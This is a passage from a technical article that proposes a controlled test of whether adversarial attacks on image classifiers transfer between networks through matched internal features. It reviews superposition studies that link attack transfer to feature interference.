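Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation in the source model and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation over ordinary images. The second term discourages changes to other features. If the attack raises the source's fur feature without changing its dog-body feature, a target unit that seems to detect fur but actually detects dogs' bodies should hardly respond.

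Some units in the target model will respond to almost any attack, so a large change in the partner isn't enough. Let $T_{ik}$ be the average change in the target's partner of feature $k$ when the attack is aimed at feature $i$, again in standard deviations. For two features, the four-way comparison used earlier for source and target models becomes

$$(T_{ii} - T_{ik}) - (T_{ki} - T_{kk}).$$

Differences in the partners' sensitivity and in the attacks' strength again cancel out. A positive result over many pairs would mean that each partner responds especially to attacks on its own feature. The researcher should also compare the partners with unmatched units of similar sensitivity and repeat the procedure with an untrained target model.

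No published study appears to have done all of this, although several have done parts of it. Nakka and Alahi attacked individual channels through the image but recorded only the target model's predictions. Inkawhich and colleagues measured changes inside the target model, but they used classifiers for whole classes instead of matched features.

#### Evidence from superposition

Studies of superposition provide the closest evidence because they connect attacks to known features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained the synthetic networks mentioned earlier to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. A layer with fewer units than classes forced the class directions to interfere. The networks represented the same classes throughout, but attack transfer varied with the correlations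 between inputs. It was 5% with independent inputs, which let different seeds arrange the classes differently. Correlating the inputs for pairs of classes raised it to 33%, and correlating them across all the classes, which forced nearly the same arrangement, raised it to 98%.

They also tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. An attack that changed a truck into a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as the angles between the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. But the features were the output classes, which can be matched between networks by their labels. Middle-layer features would be a harder test because no labels identify them.

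*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that in the last stage of a ResNet18, an ordinary image activated 126 autoencoder latents on average, while an image altered by an iterative attack activated 351. This suggests that disrupting one feature alone may be difficult, which would complicate a feature disruption test, although the attack was not designed to be selective. Some of the extra latents may also reflect the autoencoder's poor fit to unusual activations. Matched units, or latents that recur in nearly every run, would be safer starting points for the test.

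If the partner feature doesn't respond to the attack, the match could be false, or the attack could have increased the source feature's activation through interference specific to the source model. Larger perturbations would help separate these explanations. If the partner responds once fur is visible in the altered image but not to a faint perturbation, the two networks probably share the feature but not the same weakness in detecting it.

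If the matched feature in the target model did respond, the researcher could run the attacked image again with that feature held at its original value. If this reduced the attack's success more than fixing an equally sensitive unmatched unit did, it would show that the attack works partly through the matched feature.
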